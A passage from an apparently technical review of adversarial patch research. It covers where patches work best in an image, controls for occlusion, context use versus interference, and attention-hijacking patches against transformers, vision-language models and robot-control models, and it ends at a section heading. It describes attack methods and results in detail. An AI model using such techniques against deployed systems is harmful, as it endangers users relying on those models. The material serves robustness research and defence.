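It is also unclear how much of the sweep the results cover. Ten patches at three sizes on 50,000 pictures give 1.5 million combinations, and testing each at 12,544 grid positions would require about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ placements. The paper reports 1.1 × 10⁸ forward passes, or 0.6% of that. The researchers explain that they processed pictures in batches and skipped positions where the patch would stick out of the frame, which still leaves about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ placements. Batching could account for the rest if each "pass" handled 128 pictures at once. But the paper also describes the published dataset as about 100 million predictions,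 enough for complete maps of only about 10,000 of the 1.5 million combinations.

### Why the best position overstates sensitivity

A picture that flips at only one of 7,744 positions counts the same in these flip rates as a picture that flips at all of them. The chance of finding at least one flip rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each position had an independent 1% chance of flipping the label, a sweep of 100 positions would flip 63% of pictures:

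1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Real positions overlap, so the chance rises more slowly, but adding positions can never lower the best result.

The 50-pixel "Plate" patch flipped ResNet-50's prediction on 84% of pictures at its best position and 39% at random positions. For "Guitar", the rates were 94% and 32%. "Guitar" was therefore more effective than "Plate" when each was at its best position, but less effective at random positions.

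Dividing the random rate by the best-position rate gives a rough idea of how the flips are spread across positions. Among pictures that "Plate" can flip at all, it flips them at about 46% of positions on average. For "Guitar", the figure is about 34%.

The best-position rate also hides much of the effect of patch size. Reducing the width of "Plate" from 50 to 25 pixels lowered its flip rate from 39% to 19% at random positions, but only from 84% to 79% at the best position.

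The paper also plots the share of pictures that flip at more than a fraction q of positions. This measure is more informative because it distinguishes pictures with one weak spot from pictures that flip almost anywhere. At 50 pixels, "Guitar" flips more pictures than "Plate" when q is below about 40%, and fewer when q is higher.

Best-position scores are especially misleading when regions differ in size. If a lawn has room for 2,000 patch positions and a dog has room for 400, the lawn offers five times as many chances for a flip. Comparing the average flip rate in each region removes this advantage, and so does sampling the same number of random positions from both.

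To check whether a position in a picture is really a weak spot, an experimenter can find where the "Plate" patch scores highest and then test the "Guitar" patch in the same place. If the high score came from a chance match between the picture and the "Plate" pattern, it should mostly disappear with "Guitar".

### Separating covering from adversarial content

A pasted patch hides part of the image and adds optimised content, and either effect can change the predicted label. Running the same sweep with plain or random patches would help separate the two, but the PatchMap paper reports no such control.

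Tests by Pintor and colleagues suggest that many flips do not depend on the patch's target class. The researchers tried their patches on three networks trained to resist small adversarial changes and three ordinary networks that they had not used to make the patches. Both groups lost a similar amount of accuracy, but the resistant networks almost never predicted the target class. Their errors could come from the patch covering part of the image or from a more general disturbance. PatchMap counts any wrong label as a success, but it also stores the predicted label, so users could count flips to "plate" separately.

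The smaller PatchMap patches raise further doubts because they are shrunken copies of patches that Pintor and colleagues optimised only at 50 pixels. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, tested targeted patches on a ResNet-50 and found that success fell steeply once a patch was narrower than about 30% of the picture's width. A 10-pixel patch is only 4% as wide as the picture, so little of the original pattern may survive. Its flip rate of about 70% may be largely due to the thousands of places where it could cover something important.

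A good control would move a plain grey patch and a pixel-shuffled copy of the original patch across the same positions. Shuffling keeps the colours but destroys the pattern, so if "Plate" changed the model's decision on 39% of pictures at random positions and its shuffled copy did so on 25%, the pattern would account for the remaining 14 percentage points.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the random patches were this kind of control. They lowered the robot's success rate by 16 points in the upper left and by less than 4 points in the other corners, so the effect of covering part of the image also depends on position.

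Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, ran a similar control on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. They divided each picture into a 7 by 7 grid, altered up to four cells, and compared the new answer with the original. Blanking the cells left the similarity between the answers at 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Optimised content lowered it to between 0.54 and 0.56, so most of the effect came from the content.

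### Choosing a position without a full sweep

Several attacks choose the position from another kind of map, which takes less computation than a sweep. PatchMap used a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as background or as part of an object. It placed the patch where it covered the most pixels that the network confidently assigned to an object, without querying the classifier.

Placing the 50-pixel "Plate" patch this way instead of at random raised its flip rate on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%. The average gain across the four ordinary networks tested was 6.5 percentage points, although the paper reports 8. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, the gain was 3 points.

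On ResNet-50, using segmentation to place the patch closed only about a sixth of the gap between random positions and the best position. In the paper's example maps, the most damaging positions were mostly on the object, but much of the object was not especially sensitive. The whole gain could also come from covering the object, since a patch there hides more of what the classifier uses.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, chose the region with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that weights the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer by their influence on the class score and adds them up. They called the set of pixels with values above a threshold the contributing feature region. On CIFAR-10, blacking out everything outside this region reduced the classifiers' accuracy by at most 3%, while blacking out the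 region itself reduced it by at least 60%.

This is weaker evidence that the map had found the decisive area than it looks, because the region was probably very large. Qian and colleagues describe it as smaller than the rest of the picture, but when they attacked it, they changed 2,333 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, or 76%. If the region was equally large in the blackout test, blacking it out removed three quarters of the picture, which would harm accuracy almost wherever the region lay. A control region of equal area but lower attribution would show how much the position mattered, but the paper doesn't report one.

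The researchers also shrank the region by raising the threshold, and the attack's success rate did not fall. They took this as further evidence that the most important pixels were still inside the region. But the attack was already succeeding on nearly every picture, so the success rate could hardly distinguish a well-chosen region from any other large one.

Fendley and colleagues compared positions more directly by optimising patches for 100 target classes and placing them where a gradient-based attribution map was highest, where it was lowest, or at random. The highest-scoring positions gave a slight advantage that was not statistically significant. Optimising a patch for the type of position where it would be placed mattered more. However, their patches had to work on any picture, so the result may not hold for edits optimised for a single picture and position. When Ozbulak and colleagues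 optimised edits for individual pictures, the centre needed smaller edits than the frame.

Occlusion may be a better guide for choosing a position. Ai and colleagues blanked each of the 49 cells and ranked them by how much the model's answer changed. They then optimised content in the top-ranked cells to push the answer towards a chosen text. For the model BLIP-2 on a classification task, the answer reached a similarity of 0.86 to that text, compared with 0.71 when they chose the cells in random order. Blanking changed the answers only slightly, but it still helped to identify cells where optimised content would change them a lot.

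Dutta and Zhang also considered how visible the edit would be. For every possible position of the patch, they added up

Grad-CAM value / human sensitivity

over the pixels inside it. Human sensitivity is high in smooth areas, where people notice small changes, and low in textured ones. They placed the patch at the position with the highest total and only then optimised its content. A patch of fur with moderate attribution can therefore outrank a smooth nose with high attribution, so the chosen position is not necessarily where the model is most sensitive.

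The attack made each of the four networks predict the chosen class for more than 99% of ImageNet pictures. This is weak evidence that the choice of position helped, because the patch covered 14% of the picture and two older attacks with patches of that size succeeded on at least 93%. The paper's tests of individual components varied the patch size, the penalty for visible changes and the optimisation, but none varied only the position.

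The peak of an attribution map for the edited picture is also not a reliable way to find the pixels that changed the decision. Dutta and Zhang found that the peak lay outside the patch in about 70% of successful attacks on average, and in 54% on ResNet-50.

### Whether models share sensitive positions

If many models are sensitive to edits in the same place, the cause is probably something in the picture, such as a dog's head. Sensitivity found in only one model is more likely to come from that model's training or design.

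In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Learnable Patch-wise Masks*, Wei and Zhao (2023) compared gradient maps for three convolutional networks. In their examples, all three networks responded to similar parts of the object but to different parts of the background. Wei and Zhao suggest that training with labels leads every network to focus on the object, while nothing leads different networks to focus on the same part of the background.

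One study tested the idea that networks agree more about the object in a picture than about the background. It hid parts of each picture while computing edits to the whole image. Each picture was divided into squares 32 pixels wide, and an evolutionary search chose which tenth of them to hide. The search favoured masks that made an edit computed on one network more likely to fool three others. Over successive rounds, the hidden squares gathered in the background while the object stayed visible, which fits the idea.

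Hiding learned squares worked modestly better than hiding random ones. Without a mask, edits computed on Inception-v3 fooled four other ordinary networks 22.3% of the time on average. Hiding random squares raised this to 25.3%, and hiding the learned squares raised it to 28.4%, so random hiding gave about half the total improvement. Against a network trained to resist attacks, a stronger version of the attack succeeded on 34.4% of pictures with random masks and 36.6% with learned ones.

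Wei and Zhao also measured how tightly the bright pixels in each gradient map clustered, and found more clustering after masking. But the bright pixels in two maps can cluster tightly in different places, so clustering does not measure agreement between networks.

Qian and colleagues suggest that different classifiers share the regions that Grad-CAM finds, because edits to those regions often fool other networks too. But when the regions cover most of the picture, the success of these edits is only weak evidence that the networks share particular sensitive positions.

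Maps differ more between vision-language models. When Ai and colleagues blanked each cell of the same picture, the most sensitive cells varied from model to model. They illustrate this with examples but report no score for agreement. They also rescaled each map's values to sum to one, so the colours show relative sensitivity within a model but not which model is more sensitive overall. The sensitive cells also varied between pictures, so attacks that used the same cells in every picture needed more queries and worked less well.

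PatchMap could provide a larger comparison. It proposes testing the positions found on one network on a second network, but reports no results. Segmentation-guided placement beat random placement with the 50-pixel "Plate" patch on all five networks tested, which is consistent with a shared sensitivity to the object. The gains were only 3 to 7 points, though, and the networks could still be sensitive to different parts of it.

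One simple measure of agreement between two maps is the number of most sensitive positions they share. With 49 cells, the top five in two unrelated maps would share about half a cell on average. Photographs tend to have the object near the centre, which raises the overlap even between maps of different pictures. A fair baseline therefore compares one model's map with another model's map of a different picture. If the sweep runs a fresh search at each position, repeating it on the same model with new random starts shows how much of the disagreement comes from randomness in the search.

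## Editing pixels away from the object

An edit to a patch of lawn can change a classifier's label for a photograph of a dog, even though every pixel of the dog stays the same. A position sweep can find such a patch, but a successful edit there is consistent with two explanations. The classifier may treat grass as evidence for "dog" in ordinary photographs too. Or the lawn may normally have little effect on the label, but unusual content there may interfere with what the network computes about the dog.

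### A patch in the corner

Karmon and colleagues tested their 42 by 42 corner patches on Inception V3, a convolutional network, using ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. Each search aimed at a random target class and ran for up to 10,000 iterations. The success rate depended on the criterion:

- In 79% of trials, the network gave the target class a probability of at least 90%.
- In 91%, the target class had the highest score.
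- In 98%, the label changed to any class other than the original.

The number of trials is unclear. The researchers describe 100 combinations of picture, target and position, but report the 79% as a share of 110 and later mention 75 successes out of 100. A more serious limitation is that these patches contained pixel values outside the valid range, so no real photograph could include them.

They also made reusable patches for 14 target classes, optimising each one at random positions on 100 pictures. When they pasted the patches into the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures, those with valid pixel values removed the original label in 79% of cases and produced the target label in 74%. Many of the patches looked like small versions of the target, with features such as fur and eyes. A classifier has to choose one label for the whole picture, so a small cat in the corner can score higher than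 the main object even if the classifier doesn't use the cat as context for identifying that object.

Patches made for one picture were much more fragile. Moving such a patch by one pixel restored the original label with high confidence. Copying it to another picture failed unless the researchers also copied a wide border of the original pixels around it. Familiar scenery, such as a lawn, stays recognizable when it moves by one pixel, so the patch is unlikely to work by imitating scenery. This suggests interference, although the network may also use the corner's ordinary content.

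Karmon and colleagues then tested whether gradients could locate the patch. Starting from an edited picture, they adjusted all the pixels step by step, either to restore the original class or to move away from the target class, and added up the changes at each pixel. In some pictures, the area outside the patch changed at least as much as the patch itself, and in others the patch hardly changed. These totals show where further changes would most easily correct the label, which is not necessarily the region that was edited.

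### How a distant pixel can reach the decision

In a convolutional network, each unit reads a small window of the layer below. Stacking layers widens the unit's receptive field, which is the part of the picture that can affect it. The width of the field is

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1)·s_l,

where k_l is the width of the window in layer l, and s_l is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring units in the layer it reads. Ten layers with windows 3 units wide give a receptive field of 21 pixels. If the network also discards every second unit after each pair of layers, s_l doubles each time and the field grows to 125 pixels.

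Pixels near the edge of a unit's receptive field usually have less influence on the unit because fewer paths connect them to it. For example, two layers with 3-unit windows cover five pixels along a single row, and those pixels have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to the unit. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) found that patches used to attack ResNets worked best near the centre of the image, even in photographs whose main object was in a corner, and they suggest a similar reason.

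Many convolutional classifiers then average the features from all positions before computing the class scores, a step called global average pooling. Because the scores are a linear function of the averaged features, the overall margin is the average of the margins at each position. On a 7 by 7 grid with an average margin of 2, content that affects only one position must lower the margin there by 98 to produce a tie. If it affects nine positions, a drop of about 11 at each is enough. Ordinary grass is unlikely to have an effect this large, but optimised content may.

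### Changing labels at a distance

With a segmentation network, which labels each pixel, an experimenter can see exactly which labels a distant edit changes. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, used two masks that do not overlap. M marks the pixels that the search may edit, and F marks the pixels whose labels it should change. With x′ = x + M⊙δ, the search minimises

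Σ_{j in F} J(t_j, f_j(x′)) + Σ_{j not in F} J(y_j, f_j(x′)).

Here f_j is the network's output at pixel j, J is the cross-entropy, t_j is the wrong label the attacker wants, and y_j is the label before the edit. The first sum pushes the pixels in F towards the wrong labels, and the second keeps the labels of all other pixels unchanged.

The researchers tested the network on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, sized 512 by 1,024 pixels. They edited only static areas, such as road and buildings, and tried to make the network mislabel moving objects, such as cars, as the nearest background class. They then required the edits to stay a minimum distance from every moving object. The table gives the percentage of targeted pixels that received the wrong label under the L∞ attack. The search stopped at 90%, so that is the highest possible score.

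| Network | No minimum | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
| PSANet | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN is a plain convolutional network. DRN spreads out its filters to cover more of the picture, and PSPNet pools features over areas of several sizes. In PSANet and DANet, every position can draw on features from all the others. All the networks except DRN share a ResNet backbone, so the difference probably comes from the extra modules for gathering context.

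Sensitivity to distant edits seems to depend more on whether a network has a long-range connection than on its accuracy. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive, but their accuracy figures fit this only loosely. On a scale from 0 to 1, DANet scored 0.67 on untouched pictures and FCN 0.66, yet DANet was far more sensitive. DRN was also more sensitive than FCN, although it scored only 0.64.

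The effect of distance is also hard to isolate, because a larger minimum distance leaves fewer pixels to edit. PSPNet's fall from 60% to 23% could be due partly to the smaller mask. Using masks of equal area at each distance would remove this problem.

To find the most sensitive background areas, the researchers divided the editable region into blocks of 60 by 120 pixels and added a group sparsity penalty to the loss:

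λ Σ_t ‖M_t⊙δ‖₂,

where M_t is the mask for block t. The norm is not squared, so the cost of changing a block rises in proportion to the size of the change, even for tiny changes. If a small change of length r in one block would lower the rest of the loss by 3r, the block stays untouched at λ = 5 but not at λ = 2. A squared penalty costs almost nothing near zero, so it would leave faint changes in every block.

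The researchers kept the blocks with the largest changes and repeated the search in those blocks without the sparsity penalty. When they kept only 5% of the editable pixels, the attack changed the predicted labels of 44% of the targeted pixels for PSANet and 21% for PSPNet and DANet, but only 1% for FCN. Random blocks of the same total area would be a useful control. The results for FCN and PSANet on a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, match the Cityscapes figures exactly at all four sparsity levels. This is probably a copying error, so the PASCAL VOC figures are not reliable as independent support.

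Another experiment placed the same patch in the centre of every picture. The researchers optimised it on 100 pictures and tested it on 400 others. This table gives the percentage of all pixels whose label changed, for patches covering different shares of the picture.

| Network | 1.0% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| DRN | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
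| PSPNet | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
| PSANet | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

These figures include the pixels under the patch. At the largest patch size, those pixels could account for half of FCN's changed labels but only about a tenth of PSPNet's. Most of PSPNet's changed labels were therefore outside the patch.

### Making a detector miss an object

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, tried to make the detector YOLOv2 miss every object of one class by placing a patch in the top left corner of the picture. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels in a 416 by 416 picture, just under 6% of the area. They used only pictures in which no object of the attacked class overlapped the patch. They also ignored false detections at the patch, so the patch could not succeed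 just by looking like an object.

The patch lowered average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 76.0 to 55.4 on PASCAL VOC pictures. Trains and aeroplanes lost the most, about 35 points each. A white patch left the score at 76.3, random noise at 76.2 and an out-of-context patch at 75.9. Since covering the corner barely changed the score, the drop came from the patch's optimised content. The controls suggest interference for this corner, but they do not test whether the detector uses the rest of the background.

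The researchers then limited the use of context during training in three ways. Their main method, Grad-Defense, computes the gradient of each detection with respect to the features in an intermediate layer and penalises the part that lies outside the object's box. Another method pastes objects into unrelated scenes. The third replaces the filters in the later layers with 1 by 1 filters, which cannot combine neighbouring positions. The table compares the average precision with and without a reusable patch for each class.

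| Training | No patch | With patch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9 | 56.2 | 20.6 |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1 | 64.8 | 11.3 |
| Objects in unrelated scenes | 65.7 | 60.4 | 5.3 |
| 1 by 1 filters | 59.6 | 59.6 | 0 |

Grad-Defense nearly halved the damage while lowering the score on untouched pictures by less than one point. Much of the influence that the patch exploited was apparently unnecessary for ordinary detection. However, penalizing gradients can also make a gradient search less effective without removing the vulnerability, so it would be useful to test the defense with an attack that does not use gradients.

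The network with 1 by 1 filters was immune to the patch but lost 17 points on untouched pictures. Smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity and make large objects harder to detect, as Saha and colleagues point out, so the loss does not measure how much context helps.

Distance can weaken an attack even on a detector that processes the whole picture at once. In an indoor scene studied in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a patch lost its effect when it was about 400 pixels from the object. This distance depended on the sizes of the patch and the object and on the resolution of the scene.

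### Attention as a direct connection

A vision transformer cuts the picture into squares, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. At that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 tokens. Many of these networks add a class token, which combines information from the others and is used to predict the label.

In each layer, every token i computes a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The weight that token i gives to token j is

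a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d),

where d is the length of the keys. Token i then receives the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights. A square in the corner can therefore affect the class token in a single layer. If all 197 keys score equally, each has a weight of about 0.5%. If an edit raises one key's score by 8, its weight jumps to 94%, leaving very little for the squares that contain the dog.

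In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain why one key can attract almost every query. In trained transformers, the queries and keys often form two clusters some distance apart, so moving a single key towards the queries raises its score for nearly all of them. An ordinary search tends to miss this because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. They therefore added a term to the loss that favours raising the scores of the patch's key before the softmax.

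The test used a single 16 by 16 pixel patch, covering 0.5% of the picture, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network still classified correctly. ViT-B and DeiT-B are transformers with similar designs but different training.

| Network | No patch | Corner, ordinary loss | Corner, attention loss | Centre, ordinary loss | Centre, attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
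| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – | 31.1 | – |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 20.9 | 11.7 |

Moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by another 18 points but made little difference to the transformers. A successful edit in a far corner is therefore weak evidence that the corner is especially important to a transformer.

Gu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-small, in the same way. An adversarial edit to one square changed the transformer's label on 61.5% of pictures and the ResNet's on 30.6%. Ordinary corruptions, such as blur, affected the ResNet more. Applied to 32 of the 196 squares, they changed its label on 3.7% of pictures, compared with 1.8% for the transformer.

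Tests on other architectures support the idea that attention is responsible. Mixer, which also cuts pictures into squares but has no attention, had a flip rate of 31.4%. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was about as resistant as convolutional networks. These networks differ in other ways, but Gu and colleagues reduced the transformers' flip rates just by evening out their attention weights.

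Lovisotto and colleagues traced the patch's effect more directly in DETR, a detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. A 64 by 64 patch near the top left corner, optimized with the combined loss, lowered one version's average precision from 54.4 to 2.1. When the researchers restored the token whose key the attack targeted to its value from the unedited picture, the score rose to 48.9. Doing the same after an attack with the ordinary loss raised it only from 31.8 to 33.4. The attack with the combined loss therefore worked mostly through that one token, while the ordinary attack relied on others.

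*Patch-Fool* (2022) found that whether transformers or convolutional networks are weaker depends on how many pixels in each square the attack changes, and how strongly, so these results do not show that transformers are weaker in general. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks that draw all attention to one patch are specific to global dot-product attention, the kind described above. An earlier attack on deformable attention, in which each token samples only a few positions, needed one patch to redirect the sampling and another to carry the adversarial content.

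### What background tokens and patches do inside a model

A transformer may also store information about the object in tokens that belong to the background. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) studied this in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* by running DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, on 100 photographs. They looked for background squares that received more of the class token's attention than any square containing part of an object. Together, these "rogue" squares received 29% of the class token's attention in the last layer, and the objects received 42%.

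The rogue squares had first taken information from the class token. In layer 15, 40% of their attention went to the class token, a few layers before its attention began to concentrate on them. When Ma and colleagues prevented all squares from attending to the class token, its attention to the rogue squares fell from 29% to 12%, although this change did not directly alter that attention.

An edit to empty sky could therefore change the label by disturbing information about the dog that the network has stored there. This would differ both from the network using the sky as context and from interference by a region that normally plays no part in the decision. Some newer transformers include registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the picture. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes registers as moving this concentration of attention out of the background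 without eliminating it. If stored information makes a piece of sky sensitive to edits, the same piece should be less sensitive in a comparable model with registers.

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (*Detect and Suppress*, 2026) examined how an adversarial patch affects the internal activity of π0.5 and SmolVLA, two models that control robots from camera images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They switched the patch on and off during simulated tasks and selected the feature whose activity most consistently matched the patch's presence.

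Ten brief appearances of the patch lowered π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 26.0%. Weakening the feature whenever a detector found a patch raised the rate to 32.4%, so the feature probably accounts for some of the patch's effect, but far from all of it. The gains in the other three settings were at most 2.4 points, which could be due to chance with 500 trials each. When the patch was visible throughout, weakening the feature did not help. Weakening it constantly in runs without a patch lowered π0.5's success rate to 35.2%, so the feature is also involved in the model's normal operation.

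The detector, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, responded to random noise as reliably as to the adversarial patch, but rarely to plain white or black patches. It may therefore be detecting a noisy texture, which may not be the property that makes the patch harmful.

Editing a small region can have a large effect even without adversarial noise. Horiba and colleagues also inserted an ordinary picture of a robot gripper, which they had not optimised against the model. When the picture appeared ten times, π0.5's success fell to 4.4%, compared with 26.0% with the optimised patch. The model has to track the gripper to do its job, so the picture probably acts as misleading evidence.

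### Separating context use from interference

Many models use context when classifying ordinary pictures. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points across 35 models. Six representative models still classified an average of 13.3% of pictures correctly when only the background remained.

The amount of information the background gives about the label varies greatly between datasets. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026), networks trained on the WeedCrop dataset classified 92.2% of full pictures correctly and 91.1% of crops that were mostly background. On OpenSprayer, another farming dataset, accuracy was 93.4% on full pictures and 70.2% on the crops. Since the background in WeedCrop is nearly enough to predict the label, context use is a much more plausible explanation for the effect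 of editing the soil there than for the effect of Saha and colleagues' corner edit.

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. The backgrounds therefore contained useful information, but a network trained on whole pictures might still ignore much of it.

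Covering the object and testing what remains can also mislead. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) gives an example with a garden spider on its web. In the original photograph, the network labelled the background "spider web" and the insect "garden spider". Covering the spider changed the background's label to "garden spider", which seemed to suggest that the network was using the web as evidence of the spider. The researchers then used an image generator to remove the spider and fill in the web, and the background's label returned to "spider web". But placing the same cover on this edited picture changed the label to "garden spider" again. In this picture, the cover alone was enough to change the label, probably because nearby receptive fields included its unnatural edge.

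A better test replaces one ordinary background with another and controls for the effect of the replacement itself. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) ran this test on 23,176 composite pictures of birds, keeping each bird's position and size fixed. Some swaps changed the type of background, such as from land to water, while the control swaps used a different background of the same type. In the three vision-language models tested, changing the type moved the margin 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as the control swaps.

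The control swaps alone therefore produced 60% to 72% as much movement, which cannot be due to the type of background. The type of background did consistently affect accuracy. Putting birds on the background that matched their class improved accuracy in all 12 comparisons, and moving them from their usual background to the other type reduced it in all 12. Interference from arbitrary details is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

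If the model uses the lawn as context for the dog, replacing it with another lawn should leave the margin roughly unchanged, while replacing it with water or paving should lower the margin in most dog photographs. If the edit works only through interference, ordinary replacements should have small effects with no consistent direction, and only optimised content should cause a large drop. Both can occur in the same model, so a study should report the size of the effect from ordinary replacements beside the edit's flip rate.

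In a transformer, an experimenter can also test the connection by preventing the other tokens from attending to the grass tokens. If this stops the adversarial flips but leaves accuracy on a large set of unedited photographs unchanged, the connection makes interference possible without contributing much to ordinary recognition. If accuracy also falls, the model was using information in the grass tokens, which could be evidence from the grass or stored information about the dog. Replacing the grass in the input image with other ordinary content helps distinguish the two, because only evidence from the grass should depend on the kind of background.

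## Replacing noise with realistic content in the region

An experimenter who replaces a lawn with paving or water has to guess which realistic content might change the model's decision. A search can find such content without guessing, but an ordinary adversarial search usually returns noise. Several methods therefore search only among replacements that could appear in a photograph. They produce a counterfactual image, a realistic altered version of the picture that the model classifies differently.

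### Why noise rarely identifies a visible feature

Noise that flips a decision shows where the model is sensitive, but rarely shows whether the model was responding to an ear, a snout or the colour of the fur. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) discusses two reasons. Tiny changes across many pixels add up, and deep networks can amplify a change from layer to layer. If each of ten layers doubles the size of a change, it ends up 1,024 times as large. Both effects can occur without the changed pixels resembling a recognisable feature.

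Elliott and colleagues also point out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are both defined as the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. The two differ in which images the search for that change may consider. If a region may contain only fur, eyes, grass and other things that occur in photographs, the label can change only if those things do. A generative model, a network that produces new pictures resembling its training images, can impose this limit.

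### Filling the region under the classifier's guidance

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a fixed region. Earlier methods could change any part of the picture. To make the classifier label a photograph of a jay "bulbul", one of them changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell from the result which change mattered.

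Sobieski and colleagues fix a mask R and draw a picture x from

p(x | argmax_y′ f(y′|x) = y, (1−R)⊙x = (1−R)⊙x*).

Here x* is the original photograph, f is the classifier, y is the target class and p is the distribution of realistic pictures. The first condition requires the classifier to choose y, and the second keeps every pixel outside the mask unchanged. A targeted noise search inside a mask must meet the same two conditions, but it doesn't use p, so it can produce unrealistic content.

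To approximate this distribution, they use an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a network that has learned from pairs of damaged and complete pictures to fill in the missing part (a task called inpainting). It turns random values in the region into a plausible filling over 100 steps. Each step combines two directions:

∇log p(x_t) + s∇log f(y|x_t).

The first term makes the current picture x_t more realistic. The second raises the probability of the target class, and s sets its weight.

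In the early steps the region is mostly noise. The classifier never met such pictures in training, so its gradient is a poor guide. Sobieski and colleagues therefore give the classifier an estimate of the finished picture instead. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, provides it:

x̂₀ = x_t + σ_t²∇log p(x_t),

where σ_t² is the variance of the noise at that step. For example, suppose a pixel's values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, and the noise also has a variance of 0.04. If the noisy value is 0.9, the gradient is −(0.9 − 0.5)/0.08 = −5, and the estimate is 0.9 − 0.04 × 5 = 0.7, halfway back to the mean.

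The length of the classifier's gradient still jumped from step to step. To smooth it, they used Adam, a standard optimisation rule that averages recent gradients and divides the result by their typical size. They also divided every gradient by the length of the first one, so that every run began with a gradient of the same length.

Finally, the filling starts from a partly noised original rather than from pure noise:

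start = (1 − τ) × original + τ × noise.

At τ = 0.6, the region begins as 40% original and 60% noise, so an animal's outline can survive while its coat changes. In a test on about 2,000 pictures of zebras and sorrels (chestnut horses), each of these techniques made the results more realistic, although some of the gain from the partly noised start comes from the original content it keeps. The method also reduces the classifier's influence in the last steps, because the classifier could otherwise add adversarial detail there.

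### Choosing the region from an attribution map

The experimenter can draw the mask by hand or have segmentation software outline a named object. Sobieski and colleagues also choose it automatically from an attribution map computed with integrated gradients. They divide the picture into square cells, add up the absolute attributions in each cell, and keep the highest-scoring cells until these cover a chosen share of the picture. They use cells because keeping the highest-scoring individual pixels gives a scatter of dots. In a photograph of a squirrel, this method selected the squirrel's head when the cells were 16 pixels wide and the share was 5%.

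The main benchmark used cells only 4 pixels wide, so the edited region can still be fairly scattered. The edit may then touch several body parts, which makes it harder to tell which visible feature changed the decision.

### How to score a counterfactual image

The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. It compares two sets of pictures using features computed by Inception-v3, a convolutional network:

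FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower score is better, and identical sets of pictures score zero.

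An edited picture shares most of its pixels with its original, which lowers the FID even when the edit is bad. To avoid this, a variant called sFID splits the pictures into groups and compares the edited pictures from one group with the originals from another.

S³ measures how similar each edited picture is to its original. It is the cosine similarity between the features that another network, SimSiam, computes for the two pictures, and its maximum is 1.

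COUT measures sparsity, meaning how few of the changed pixels are enough to flip the decision. The test inserts the changed pixels into the original image, starting with the largest changes, and tracks the probabilities of the target class and the original class. The score is the average probability of the target class minus that of the original class, so it lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the target's probability goes from 0 to 0.6, 0.9, 1 and 1 over four equal steps, and the original class has the rest. The averages along the two curves are 0.75 and 0.25, so COUT is 0.5. If the label had flipped only at the last step, with target probabilities of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, COUT would be −0.75.

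The flip rate in these experiments counts only pictures that reach the target class.

### Results on three pairs of animals

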